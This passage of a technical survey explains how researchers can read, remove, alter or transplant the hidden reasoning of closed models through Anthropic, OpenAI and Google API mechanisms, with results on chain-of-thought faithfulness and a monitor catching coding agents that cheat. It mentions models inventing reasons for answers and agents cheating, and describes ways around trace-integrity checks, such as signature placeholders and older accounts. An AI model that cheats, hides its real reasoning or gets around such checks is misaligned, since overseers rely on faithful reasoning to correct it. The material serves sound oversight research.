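The sum covers every trace the model might write. The first factor is the chance that it writes a particular trace, and the second is the chance that it then gives the answer *a*. Adding a cue replaces *q* with *q*′ in both factors. The cue may change the answer by changing the trace, or directly, since the model also reads the question when it answers. Editing the trace changes only *r* in the second factor and keeps *q* the same, so any systematic change in the answers must come from the trace.

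One of Gemini's traces contains the sentence "Let's work backward from the professor's answer". This looks like the step where the cue began to determine the answer, but the model might have chosen that option anyway. Resampling from that sentence would help to show which happened, but outsiders could do that only with R1 and QwQ, not with Gemini. Macar and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities another way, by removing a hint from the question but keeping part of the trace, and this also requires write access to the trace.

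Prompt changes are still useful for other purposes. In its guide to Claude 3.7, Anthropic advised developers to read the model's thinking and then adjust their prompts. This is a sensible way to get better answers, even if the trace didn't produce those answers.

### A test that plants nothing

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no cues. They asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the things compared, so one answer must be yes and the other no. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked the reverse, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no.

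The team used 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model scored at least 50 percentage points higher on one version than on the other and its mistakes matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 1,024-token thinking limit, had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven, or 0.14%, and GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, had 13.49%.

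These rates depend on which answer each response supports, so researchers can calculate them for a model that hides its trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example. Google's API wasn't returning its raw thoughts in the spring of 2025, but the prompt told every model to reason step by step before answering, so Gemini's result probably comes from the reasoning in its visible reply.

Being able to read the responses helped the team explain why Claude 3.7's rate went up slightly when they raised its limit to 64,000 tokens. On some questions, the model with the small limit had declined to answer for lack of information, while the model with the large limit had reasoned for longer and made up reasons to answer yes or no.

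The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of whether the answers depended on the traces. A model that has learned where India is will get both questions right with or without its trace. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Who can still read raw traces

In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) sent requests to 55 reasoning models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. They sorted the models by whether each returned the raw trace, a summary, an encrypted string or nothing. They counted 35 models as returning raw traces, including Claude and all the open-weight families. OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok returned only a summary and an encrypted copy.

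Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this, describing Claude's readable reasoning as always a summary. Anthropic should know, and a label can explain the disagreement. The survey's category for raw traces is "reasoning.text", which OpenRouter puts on reasoning it receives as ordinary text. The label doesn't distinguish raw reasoning from a summary. According to the documentation that Willison quoted, Anthropic kept the same format when it moved from raw traces to summaries, so a program written for Claude 3.7's raw thinking would accept Claude 4's summaries without any sign of the change. Anyone who remembered that Anthropic needed summaries only 5% of the time in May 2025 also had some reason to expect raw text.

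Without Claude, the survey contains no closed model that returns its raw trace. The correction also affects a small comparison in the same study. Shiromani and Richter had a monitor look for cheating by coding agents, using either the agents' running commentary or their hidden reasoning. At one cut-off, the monitor missed 14 cheats in the commentary for which hidden reasoning had also been captured, and it caught 8 of those from the hidden reasoning. They report that it caught 3 of the 5 cheats with raw reasoning and 5 of the 9 with GPT-5.4's summaries. Four of the five "raw" cases came from Claude. If Claude's text was also a summary, only one case, from a DeepSeek model, involved a raw trace, which is too few for a comparison.

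*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, makes the same mistake. It lists "enabled" as a display mode in which Claude returns its raw reasoning, and from this draws the broader conclusion that Anthropic chose transparency where OpenAI chose abstraction. The word probably comes from the setting that turns on Claude's thinking, which doesn't determine how much of it the user sees. The two companies' policies on showing raw reasoning are now much alike.

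### When researchers treat summaries as traces

A summary leaves out most of what the model wrote. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) puts Claude's hidden reasoning at about five times the length of the summary. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) object that researchers treat raw traces and summaries as interchangeable evidence. They argue that a summary may omit hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, or add claims with no basis in the trace. They did not measure how often this happens, because their experiments used open-weight models.

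For a test like Chua and Evans's, the omissions matter most. If a summary doesn't mention the professor, the model may still have written three sentences about the professor that the summarizer left out, whereas a raw trace would include them. A rate of acknowledgement measured on summaries therefore depends partly on the summarizer, and it shouldn't be compared with the 68% for Gemini's raw thoughts. A mention of the cue in a summary is better evidence, though not proof, that the model mentioned it.

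*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows how easily the two get mixed up. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to answer more factual questions, and got more of them wrong, when its thinking limit was higher. To find out why, the researchers read its thought summaries. In one attempt with a limit of 256 tokens, the summary breaks off with a plan to look for the figure, and the model said it didn't know. With a higher limit, the summary includes "It appears I'm getting confirmation", and the model gave a confident wrong answer. The researchers conclude that a low limit interrupts the reasoning, making the model abstain.

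The explanation is plausible and resembles what Arcuschin and colleagues found in Claude 3.7's responses. But the sense of growing confirmation may come from the summarizer's wording, and the reasoning may have broken off at a different point from the summary. The evidence for the increase in wrong answers is stronger, because the researchers changed the limit themselves and could count the answers without reading the reasoning.

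## Anthropic's signed thinking blocks

Each of Anthropic's thinking blocks contains a readable field for a summary of Claude's reasoning and a signature that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. The summaries replaced the raw reasoning that users could previously read, but Claude still gets its full reasoning back from the signature.

### One block from creation to return

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and Claude reasons through the problem before answering. If the user has set the display option to "summarized", a second model condenses this reasoning, in this case into a few lines of division that end with 21. If the option is "omitted", the default on the newest models, the readable field is empty. The user pays for the full reasoning in both cases.

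Anthropic's server encrypts Claude's reasoning and puts it in the thinking block's signature. The user's software sends the block back with the next question, and the server verifies and decrypts the signature and adds the original reasoning to the text that Claude reads.

If the user changes the 21 in the summary to a 7 before sending the block back, Claude will still read reasoning that ends in 21, because the server rebuilds it from the signature. The API ignores text added to an empty field, but Anthropic is less explicit about an altered summary. The API may ignore the change or reject the request, but Claude presumably wouldn't read the new text in either case.

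Anthropic notes that signatures are much longer in Claude 4 and later models, where the readable field holds a summary instead of the raw trace. This is probably because the signature now has to contain the raw trace, whereas before it was only needed to verify text that the user could already see.

On 23 January 2026, thinking blocks that Claude had produced on one cloud platform failed verification on another with an "Invalid signature" error. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between its own API, Amazon's and Google's during the incident. It later warned that responses from an eight-hour window might keep causing errors if users moved them between platforms. Presumably most of those users had not edited their blocks, so the error doesn't prove tampering.

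### Ignored and rejected edits

According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, a signature that the user has altered, shortened or emptied fails verification, and the whole request returns a 400 error, the standard web code for a bad request. Adding text to an empty readable field does not cause an error.

Claude can produce several thinking blocks in a row, and Anthropic also requires any such run in the latest assistant message to match what Claude generated. For example, newer models sometimes write a short progress update between tool calls for the person watching. The update arrives as a thinking block with its own signature, immediately before the tool call it introduces, and a block of ordinary reasoning may come just before it. A user can't swap these two blocks, edit either of them, or keep the update and drop the reasoning. The API rejects such changes with an error that the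 blocks "cannot be modified". The error refers to the latest assistant message, but Anthropic warns that the mismatch can be in any of Claude's turns.

Researchers who collect summaries of Claude's reasoning may also collect progress updates, which are notes Claude wrote for an audience. When the display option is set to "summarized", nothing distinguishes the two. The readable version of an update is also a summary, but Claude gets the full note when the block is sent back.

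Once a turn is over, users can delete whole thinking blocks from it, as long as they don't remove one from between two that they keep. They can't rewrite a block or take a sentence out of it. They also can't supply the opening words of the reply, because Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefills.

Even a thinking block that the user returns unchanged may not reach Claude. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and some older models, the API removes the thinking from earlier turns. By default, it keeps that thinking for Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on and all the newest models. If a user switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, the API disables thinking for that request without returning an error, and may also remove thinking blocks.

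### Redacted blocks

The API sometimes encrypts part of Claude's reasoning for safety reasons and returns it as a redacted thinking block, which has no readable text. An omitted block, by contrast, is an ordinary thinking block whose summary the user hasn't requested.

Redacted blocks count as thinking blocks under the ordering rules, and users must return them unchanged when they continue a conversation that uses tools. A program that saves only blocks labelled "thinking" will lose the redacted ones without warning and break the sequence. Claude can presumably read the redacted blocks, since Anthropic wants them back so that Claude can continue its reasoning.

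The distinction between redacted and ordinary blocks means less now that all raw reasoning is hidden, though Anthropic still tells developers to expect both.

### Which models can read a block

Anthropic sells Claude in several lines. Haiku is for fast, high-volume work, Sonnet and Opus are more capable, and Fable is the most capable line generally available. Mythos has the same capabilities as Fable, but only approved organisations can use it. Each thinking block records which model produced it, and only certain models can read it.

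Reasoning can generally move to a newer or more capable model, but not the other way. Every Claude model can read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those three lines. Opus 5.5 can read blocks from Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but neither can read blocks from Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks and those of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. No other model can read blocks from Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Some of these combinations work only on Anthropic's API and one of the two versions of Claude sold through Google Cloud.

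If a model can't read a block, the API leaves it out and the request still succeeds. *Preserved thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, tells users to keep sending the whole conversation anyway, because the model that produced the blocks can read them again if the conversation returns to it.

Switching models mid-conversation can lead a researcher to misread a result. If a conversation starts on Fable 5.2 and continues on Opus 5.5, Opus answers without any of Fable's reasoning, and an ordinary response doesn't show this. The switch can also be automatic. If Fable 5.2 refuses a request, an optional setting lets Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answer instead, and neither can read Fable's blocks. To check for missing reasoning, a researcher can add a special header to each request. The response then includes input_transformations, which lists each block the API dropped and the reason.

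### The prefix check

Before September 2026, a user could return an unedited thinking block even after changing everything else in the conversation. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with a prefix check, in which the API tests whether everything before a returned block is the same as when Claude produced the block. This prefix includes the tool definitions, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and every earlier message. Anthropic added the check mainly to make it harder for others to extract Claude's reasoning and train rival models on it.

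If a user changes one element of a conversation, existing thinking blocks after it fail the check and those before it pass. The tools and system prompt count as the start of the conversation, so changing either makes every existing block fail. The server normally keeps no copy of the conversation, so each block probably contains some kind of fingerprint of everything before it, which the server can recompute. This is an inference, since Anthropic describes what the check compares but not how it works.

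Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists common changes that make later blocks fail. These include rewriting, reordering or deleting an earlier turn, but also routine ones such as updating the date in the system prompt, adding a tool, or inserting a reminder in one request and removing it from the next. For images and documents, the check compares the files themselves, so the same picture can have a new web address, but putting a different picture at the old address makes later blocks fail.

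A tool list can change without the user doing anything, because some developers have the API fetch the list from an outside server with each request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says such a change counts as an edit for Fable 5.2's blocks, but not for those of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

Users can add new messages at the end and change settings such as the length limit or Claude's effort level. They can also append a turn that another company's model wrote. The check compares the conversation as the user sends it, so Anthropic's tools for shortening a long history on the server don't count as edits.

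A developer can add a system message that Claude sees for only one turn. The message stays in the stored history, so later blocks remain valid. This is particularly interesting for research because Claude can then read reasoning it wrote under an instruction it no longer sees. A user can't get the same result by deleting the instruction, because that would invalidate the blocks after it.

#### An error or a dropped block

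By default, a failed check returns a 400 error and Claude writes nothing. The error message identifies the block and sometimes includes what changed. Resending the same request produces the same error, and fixing the software doesn't help if the stored conversation still contains the edit.

A user who wants to keep the edit can change the setting for failed checks from "error" to "drop_block". The API then removes the failed block and every thinking block after it, and Claude answers without them. Users can also remove these blocks themselves. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap, because Claude may use more tokens to redo the removed reasoning.

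With either setting, an enforced prefix check stops Claude from reading old reasoning in a changed context. The signature prevents a user from replacing the reasoning trace *r* with *r*′, and the prefix check prevents the user from keeping *r* while replacing the question *q* with *q*′. Macar and colleagues' experiment with removed hints requires keeping *r* while changing *q*.

The rule also affects users who want to remove a password or someone's personal data from a stored conversation. Anthropic tells them to remove every thinking block after the information first appears. Deleting the information would make those blocks fail anyway, and their encrypted reasoning may repeat it.

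#### Models and accounts

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. The launch dates below come from its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The account rules come from its help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the documentation page.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default |
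| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Enforced | Not enforced by default |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Enforced | Not enforced by default |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Enforced | Enforced |

The table leaves out Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic's documents conflict on whether it runs the check. The September migration guide says it doesn't, but the current documentation lists it among the models that do. Anthropic probably added the check after launch. The guide for Mythos 5.2 describes the error as new for customers moving from Mythos 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. This suggests that Mythos 5.1 could already return the error outside Bedrock.

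"Not enforced" means that the API checks for a mismatch but allows it. On Fable 5.1, an older account can rewrite an earlier message and send back the blocks that follow it, and the old reasoning still reaches Claude unchanged. If the user has requested the input_transformations list, it shows each such block marked "thinking_mismatch_allowed". The other three models in that group presumably behave the same way. Anthropic's list of models with the check doesn't include those from before Fable 5.1, such as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so any account that can use them should be able to make these edits.

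The age of the account can thus determine whether an experiment is possible. Anthropic's test for enforcement is to send a request with an edited history and without the special header. If the API enforces the check, it returns an error that names the header. Researchers with older accounts can also turn enforcement on for a single request to see what a newer account would get.

OpenRouter, a reseller, calls the feature "prefix-locked thinking" and says that enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles a request. Some providers already return the error, and the others may start at any time. A study that edits conversations through OpenRouter could therefore get different results from one run to the next.

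### The account that made the block

On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. An account is usually the customer's whole organisation, but on Amazon Bedrock it is the AWS account, and on Google's managed version of Claude it is the Google Cloud project. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation.

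If a thinking block is sent from an account other than the one that produced it, the API drops the block and the request still succeeds. For example, a laboratory might publish the complete transcripts of an experiment on Fable 5.2, including the signatures. A second laboratory could send those conversations back to the same model and get normal-looking answers, but the model would not have received any of the original reasoning. Anthropic's migration guide tells customers who replay stored conversations to use the account that produced each one.

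Blocks from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 don't have this restriction, but the API may still leave out a block if it was produced by a different account that is no longer in good standing.

### A worked conversation

To see how these rules combine, suppose a developer runs the earlier Paris weather example on Fable 5.2 with the default settings and a system prompt that makes Claude a travel assistant.

1. The first request contains the tool definitions, the system prompt and the question. Claude returns block 1 and a call to get_weather.
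2. The second request repeats all of this and adds the tool result, 20°C and sunny. Claude returns block 2 and its answer.
3. The third request repeats everything again and adds a follow-up question about what to pack.

The table shows what happens to the two blocks if the developer makes one change to the stored conversation just before the third request.

| Change | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
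| Tool definitions or system prompt | Fails | Fails |
| Original question | Fails | Fails |
| Text typed into block 1's empty readable field | Valid, text ignored | Valid |
| Block 1's signature | Invalid | Request rejected |
| Block 1 deleted | Gone | Valid |
| Tool call | Valid | Fails |
| Tool result | Valid | Fails |
| Block 2 deleted | Valid | Gone |
| Claude's answer | Valid | Valid |
| Effort level or length limit | Valid | Valid |

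The entries for the tool call, the answer, deleting a single block, and how typing into block 1 affects block 2 are inferences from Anthropic's general rules.

If any block fails, the default setting rejects the whole request, so Claude can't use the valid block either. With "drop_block", a change to the question removes both blocks, while a change to the tool result removes only block 2. "drop_block" doesn't apply to a changed signature, so the developer has to restore the original signature or remove the block.

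Whether a block stays valid depends on when a change is made as well as where. In the second request, no block follows the tool result yet, so the developer can report 3°C and snow instead of the real 20°C and sun. Block 1 stays valid, and Claude writes block 2 in response to the false weather. Changing the result after that makes block 2 invalid.

For the same reason, the developer could change Claude's answer from "20°C and sunny" to "3°C and snowing" before asking what to pack. Claude would then read its reasoning about a sunny day in block 2, followed by an answer it never gave. If Claude wrote a third block in reply, changing that answer again would make the third block fail.

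If the developer changes the tool result in the third request and chooses "drop_block", Claude reads block 1, the tool call, the new result of 3°C and its old answer of 20°C, but not the reasoning between the result and the answer. It may notice the contradiction, so the developer would probably need to change the answer as well.

On Fable 5.1 with an account from before 31 August 2026, the same change would leave both blocks in place. Claude would read a result of 3°C and then its own earlier reasoning about 20°C. The developer still couldn't edit that reasoning, but could test whether Claude's packing advice followed the reasoning or the new weather report.

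## OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items and Gemini's thought signatures

OpenAI lets users leave a model's reasoning on OpenAI's servers or keep an encrypted copy themselves. Google attaches an encrypted copy to particular parts of Gemini's reply, most importantly to tool calls. Neither company documents a way for users to write the model's reasoning themselves. The two companies' servers check different things, so they allow different changes to the conversation around the reasoning.

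### Two ways to carry reasoning forward at OpenAI

OpenAI's main interface for reasoning models is the Responses API. Each request produces a response, which is a list of items such as messages, tool calls and reasoning. By default, OpenAI stores the response for 30 days and gives it an identifier. The user's next request can contain just a new message and that identifier, in the previous_response_id field. The server then retrieves the earlier items, including the reasoning. To keep the items longer, users can attach the response to a conversation object, which doesn't expire after 30 days.

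If a customer turns off OpenAI's data storage, or their organisation has a "Zero Data Retention" arrangement, each reasoning item arrives with the encrypted reasoning in a field called encrypted_content. The customer sends all the items back in their original order with the next message, and the server decrypts the reasoning.

Stored responses are convenient for repeated runs because a researcher can refer to the same identifier 100 times and get 100 continuations that start from the same reasoning. But the earlier messages are on OpenAI's server, so the request contains no transcript to edit. Researchers who want to change the history have to resend the items instead.

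### What a reasoning item contains

In one example, OpenAI asks a model for the capital of France. The response contains a message with the answer and a reasoning item with three fields: an identifier that starts with "rs_", the type "reasoning" and a summary. The summary describes the model considering whether to add a hint of the city's charm. OpenAI includes a summary only if the user requests one. If storage is off, the item also contains the encrypted content.

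The format also has a field called content for plain-text reasoning, which OpenAI added for its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models built on gpt-oss that work with the Responses API and provide their full chain of thought. The software that runs such a model determines whether an edit to this field reaches the model, and researchers can inspect and change that software.

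Changing the summary probably doesn't affect what a closed model reads, though OpenAI doesn't document this and there doesn't seem to be a published test. The main reason to expect no effect is that the summary is optional. The model can continue from its reasoning even if the user never requested a summary, so the server must be getting the reasoning from the stored or encrypted copy.

A researcher could test whether the summary reaches the model by writing an invented locker number into it, making sure the number appears nowhere else, and asking a question that requires it. A correct answer would show that the model had received the summary. Repeated failures would suggest that it hadn't, especially if the model could use the number when the same sentence was in an ordinary message. On GPT-6.2, the researcher would also have to check that the model still had its later reasoning, because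 OpenAI might count a changed summary as an edit to the history.

### Reasoning from earlier turns

By default, models from before GPT-5.6 read only the current turn's reasoning items, even when the history contains earlier ones. They can still read those items after a tool call, but not once the user asks the next question. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.6 introduced "persisted reasoning" on 9 July. Models in that family also read the available reasoning from earlier turns, unless the user tells them not to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the feature for GPT-6 too.

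The reasoning.context setting can override the default for which reasoning the model reads. With "current_turn", the model reads reasoning from the active turn only. With "all_turns", it also reads compatible reasoning from earlier turns. The "auto" option selects the model's default. Each response includes which of the two modes the model used.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks GPT-6.1 Sol to inspect some code and identify the likely bug, then asks it to fix the bug. Let *h* be the visible conversation up to the second request, *r*₁ the hidden reasoning from the first turn, and *y* everything the model writes next, including new reasoning. The two settings correspond to

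all_turns: *y* ~ P(*y* | *h*, *r*₁)

current_turn: *y* ~ P(*y* | *h*)

The user can send the same items in both cases, because with "current_turn" the server leaves the old reasoning out of the model's context. Outsiders can therefore remove a closed model's earlier reasoning without changing the visible conversation. If the fixes are worse without *r*₁ over many runs, the earlier reasoning probably contained something useful that the visible answer didn't. If they are just as good, the first answer may have described the bug well enough, or the model may have worked out the missing part again.

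The setting can't restore reasoning that the request doesn't include or refer to, so it has no effect when a user resends only the visible messages.

Support for the setting also varies by model. In the OpenAI developer forum post *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 accepted "all_turns", while GPT-5.2 returned an error. OpenAI's guide lists only GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol as supporting the value. GPT-5.4's acceptance doesn't prove that it read the earlier reasoning, and the post doesn't include the mode returned in the response.

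Reasoning also can't move between model families. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which OpenAI says can reuse each other's reasoning. None of them can use reasoning from GPT-5.5. If the user switches families, the API leaves out the incompatible reasoning even with "all_turns".

OpenAI is less clear about switches within a family. The same guide says that the API removes reasoning when a conversation moves to a less capable model, which would rule out carrying reasoning from Sol to Luna. This restriction may be newer than the statement about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says it starts with GPT-6.2. Either way, reasoning should be kept when a conversation moves to a more capable model in the same family.

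### When OpenAI removes a reasoning item

OpenAI gives five reasons the API may remove a reasoning item and presents most of them as protection against distillation (training one model on another's output). In each case the request can still succeed, and the response can report the removal in a list called `input_transformations`, a name Anthropic also uses.

| Reason in the response | What causes it |
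|---|---|
| turn_boundary | The item is from an earlier turn, and the model reads only current-turn reasoning |
| model_mismatch | The user has switched to another family or a less capable model |
| organization_mismatch | The item comes from another organisation, or from a different workspace under a different user |
| end_user_mismatch (from GPT-6.2) | The developer's label for the end user has changed, or is present in only one of the two requests |
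| prefix_mismatch (from GPT-6.2) | The user has inserted or edited something before the item |

The last rule is looser than Anthropic's prefix check because a user can delete a whole item without triggering it, as long as the remaining items are unchanged. A single fingerprint of the entire history would change after any deletion, so OpenAI probably records something about each item separately. This is an inference, as OpenAI doesn't explain how the check works.

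Suppose a researcher sends GPT-6.2 the hint "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" in its own message, followed by a question. After the model answers, the researcher deletes the hint and asks the model to check its answer, with "all_turns" on. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should see the reasoning it wrote while the hint was visible, but not the hint itself. This resembles Macar and colleagues' experiment with removed hints, except that they could choose how much of the trace to keep, while the researcher here has to keep or remove each hidden item as a whole.

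A deletion may also fail if it separates a reasoning item from the message that followed it. Developers working with o4-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex have reported 400 errors in this case. The same may apply to newer models, so it's safer to delete both or keep both.

Developers can also change some instructions without editing the history. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI places the text of a request's "instructions" field after the conversation. The field applies only to that request, so changing it shouldn't affect existing reasoning items. A developer message at the start of the conversation is part of the history, so editing it makes the API drop the reasoning that follows.

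GPT-6 also accepts corrections from the user while it is working, which OpenAI calls mid-turn steering. The API keeps the completed work and adds the new instruction before the model continues. Researchers can use this to intervene partway through a task, but the model receives the text as a user's instruction, not as its own thought.

### The LiteLLM incident

The program LiteLLM lets developers send requests to many companies' models in one format. It can also spread requests over several accounts so that none reaches its usage limit. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how spreading requests this way caused errors in conversations with OpenAI's reasoning models in February 2026.

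In their example, LiteLLM sends a first request for GPT-5.1-Codex to a deployment in the eastern United States on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The response contains an encrypted reasoning item. The user sends the item back with a follow-up, but LiteLLM routes this request to a deployment in western Europe, which uses another organisation's key. The server returns the error code invalid_encrypted_content with the message "Encrypted content organization_id did not match the target organization".

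The first request in a conversation always worked, so the fault looked intermittent. If LiteLLM spreads requests evenly and at random over *n* deployments in different organisations, a follow-up has a 1/*n* chance of reaching the deployment that produced its encrypted reasoning. With four deployments, about three quarters of follow-ups containing encrypted reasoning would fail.

Kankute and colleagues say the error occurs because OpenAI encrypts each organisation's reasoning with a separate key. That may be true, but the error message shows only that the server found the wrong organisation identifier. The server could detect this using one key for everyone and an identifier stored with the reasoning. In either case, one organisation can't use another's encrypted reasoning.

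LiteLLM fixed this by labeling each item with the deployment that created it and sending follow-up requests to that deployment. It adds the label to both the item's identifier and the encrypted content, because Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't always return the identifier. It removes the labels before forwarding the request, so OpenAI receives the original encrypted content.

A researcher who repeats the mistake today may get no error, because OpenAI now lists a different organisation as a reason for removing the item, and the request can go through without it. OpenAI may have changed the rule since February, or its own service may behave differently from Azure. An older forum thread, *400 Error when chaining sessions between 4.1 and o4-mini*, describes a similar case in which a user switched from o4-mini to GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, and got an error with instructions to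 remove the reasoning items.

None of the five reasons for removal covers encrypted content that the user has altered. Changing a few characters therefore probably still causes an error, since the server would have no valid reasoning to recover.

### Where Gemini's signatures appear

Gemini's replies consist of parts, such as text, images and function calls (Google's name for tool calls). A thought signature is a field on one of these parts. Which part has it depends on what Gemini does.

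When Gemini makes a single function call, the signature is attached to that call. If it makes several calls in parallel, for example to get the weather in Paris and London, only the first has a signature. If it makes calls one after another, because the second depends on the result of the first, each has its own. When a reply contains no calls, the signature is on the last part. In a streamed reply, which arrives in small pieces, that part may contain no text, so a program that discards empty parts could lose the signature.

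For Gemini 3, Google requires signatures on function calls in the current turn, even at the lowest thinking level. The server treats the latest user message with ordinary content, such as text, as the start of the turn. Tool results don't count. The first function call in each step after that message must include its signature, or the request fails with a 400 error that identifies the call.

The server doesn't check for signatures in earlier turns, but Google tells developers to return them so that Gemini keeps the full context. Leaving out a signature on text doesn't cause an error either, though Google warns that Gemini may perform worse without it.

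The August 2026 documentation covers Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and Google doesn't seem to have published separate rules for Gemini 4. Sending Gemini 4 a function call without a signature before starting an experiment would show whether it returns the same error.

### A flight and a taxi

Google's example of calls made in sequence takes three requests.

1. The user asks Gemini to check the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before. Gemini calls check_flight and attaches signature A.
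2. The user's software returns the call, signature A and the result, which is that the flight is late and leaves at 12 PM. Gemini calls book_taxi for 10 AM and attaches signature B.
3. The software returns everything so far, including both signatures, and reports that the booking succeeded. Gemini replies to the user in text.

All three requests belong to one turn because the user has written only one message. Omitting signature A from the third request therefore causes an error, even though the flight lookup is already finished. When the user sends another message, such as a request to cancel the taxi, a new turn begins and the server no longer requires either signature.

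As in the Paris weather example, researchers can report a false result in the second request. For example, they can report that the flight is on time and see whether Gemini still books a taxi.

The researcher could also wait until Gemini has booked the taxi for 10 AM, then change the departure time from 12 PM to 3 PM and return both signatures. Google describes a check that the signatures are present, but no check that the text before them is unchanged. If there is no such check, Gemini would receive its reasoning about a 12 PM flight alongside a result of 3 PM. An older account can create the same kind of conflict on Fable 5.1.

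Google tells developers to return each signature in the same part it arrived in, but doesn't document what happens if they change the function call. In Google's weather example, the call is sent back with its argument renamed from "location" to "city". This is probably a documentation error, so it isn't good evidence that the server accepts altered calls.

### Function calls that Gemini didn't make

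Some conversations contain function calls that never had a signature. A developer's program may always check the flight before calling Gemini, or the developer may have started the conversation with another company's model. For these cases, Google provides two fixed placeholders, including `skip_thought_signature_validator`, and the server skips the check if the developer puts one in the signature field. Google strongly discourages inserting calls this way but allows it where developers can't avoid it.

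The placeholder lets a researcher add an action to Gemini's history. They could write a book_taxi call for 6 AM, add the placeholder and a successful result, and ask Gemini to continue. Gemini's earlier actions would then include a taxi booked for six hours before the flight. Gemini might correct the time, accept it or invent a reason for it.

The placeholder contains no reasoning, though, so Gemini gets the action without any hidden thoughts behind it. The researcher can't use it to add a thought such as "the user likes to arrive early". They could write that sentence as ordinary text in the reply, but then it would be part of the visible conversation.

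Researchers might also be able to use the placeholder to delete reasoning. If they replaced signature A with it, Gemini should still receive the check_flight call but not the thoughts stored in the signature. They could then compare the result with a run that keeps signature A. This would need testing, because Google documents the placeholder only for calls that never had a signature.

### The two designs compared

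The table compares GPT-6.2 with Gemini 3, since these are the newest models for which each company documents its rules in detail.

| Change | GPT-6.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | No documented way to add reasoning. Adding earlier messages removes the reasoning after them | No documented way to add reasoning. The placeholder allows added function calls |
| Alter | Altered encrypted content probably causes an error. Editing the history removes the reasoning after the edit | Google doesn't document the effect of altering a signature, and describes no check on the surrounding text |
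| Remove | Users can exclude all reasoning from earlier turns, or delete whole items | Users can leave out signatures on text and in earlier turns, but not on current function calls |
| Move to another conversation | The API removes items from another organisation, and items that follow inserted or edited text | Google describes no limit, but wants each signature on its original part |

The flight example shows how the checks differ. If a researcher changed the departure time after GPT-6.2 had booked the taxi, the API would drop the reasoning that led to the booking, because that reasoning came after the edited result. The model would see the 10 AM booking and the 3 PM flight without its explanation for the booking. Gemini 3 might still have that explanation, so the same edit could test whether it follows old reasoning that conflicts with new evidence. On GPT-6.2, the edit would test only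 how the model handles an unexplained conflict.

Whether reasoning can be moved between conversations depends on the model's age as well as the company. OpenAI's prefix rule starts with GPT-6.2, so GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol should accept a reasoning item from a different conversation if the organisation and model family match. A researcher could have the model solve two versions of a problem that differ by one number, then give it the hidden reasoning from one version with the question from the other. Mouseli and Moayedi did something similar with their file-moving agent, but they could read the reasoning they transplanted. With OpenAI's models, the researcher would know which question the reasoning came from but not what it contained.

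## Prefilled replies and visible reasoning as substitutes

Outsiders can't write a closed model's hidden reasoning, but they can write much of the other text in its context. Researchers can put a visible, altered reasoning trace there instead, but the model may not treat it as its own reasoning.

### Four places to put an altered trace

In the earlier television problem, a researcher might want a closed model to continue from working that uses 20% instead of the question's 24%.

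A researcher who wants to insert a faulty sentence into a model's hidden reasoning could try a prefill. The request ends with an unfinished reply that starts with a thinking tag, contains the faulty sentence and then breaks off. The model has to continue from the last word, but it treats the text as the start of its answer to the user. The tag is ordinary text in that answer and doesn't open the separate section where the model does its hidden reasoning.

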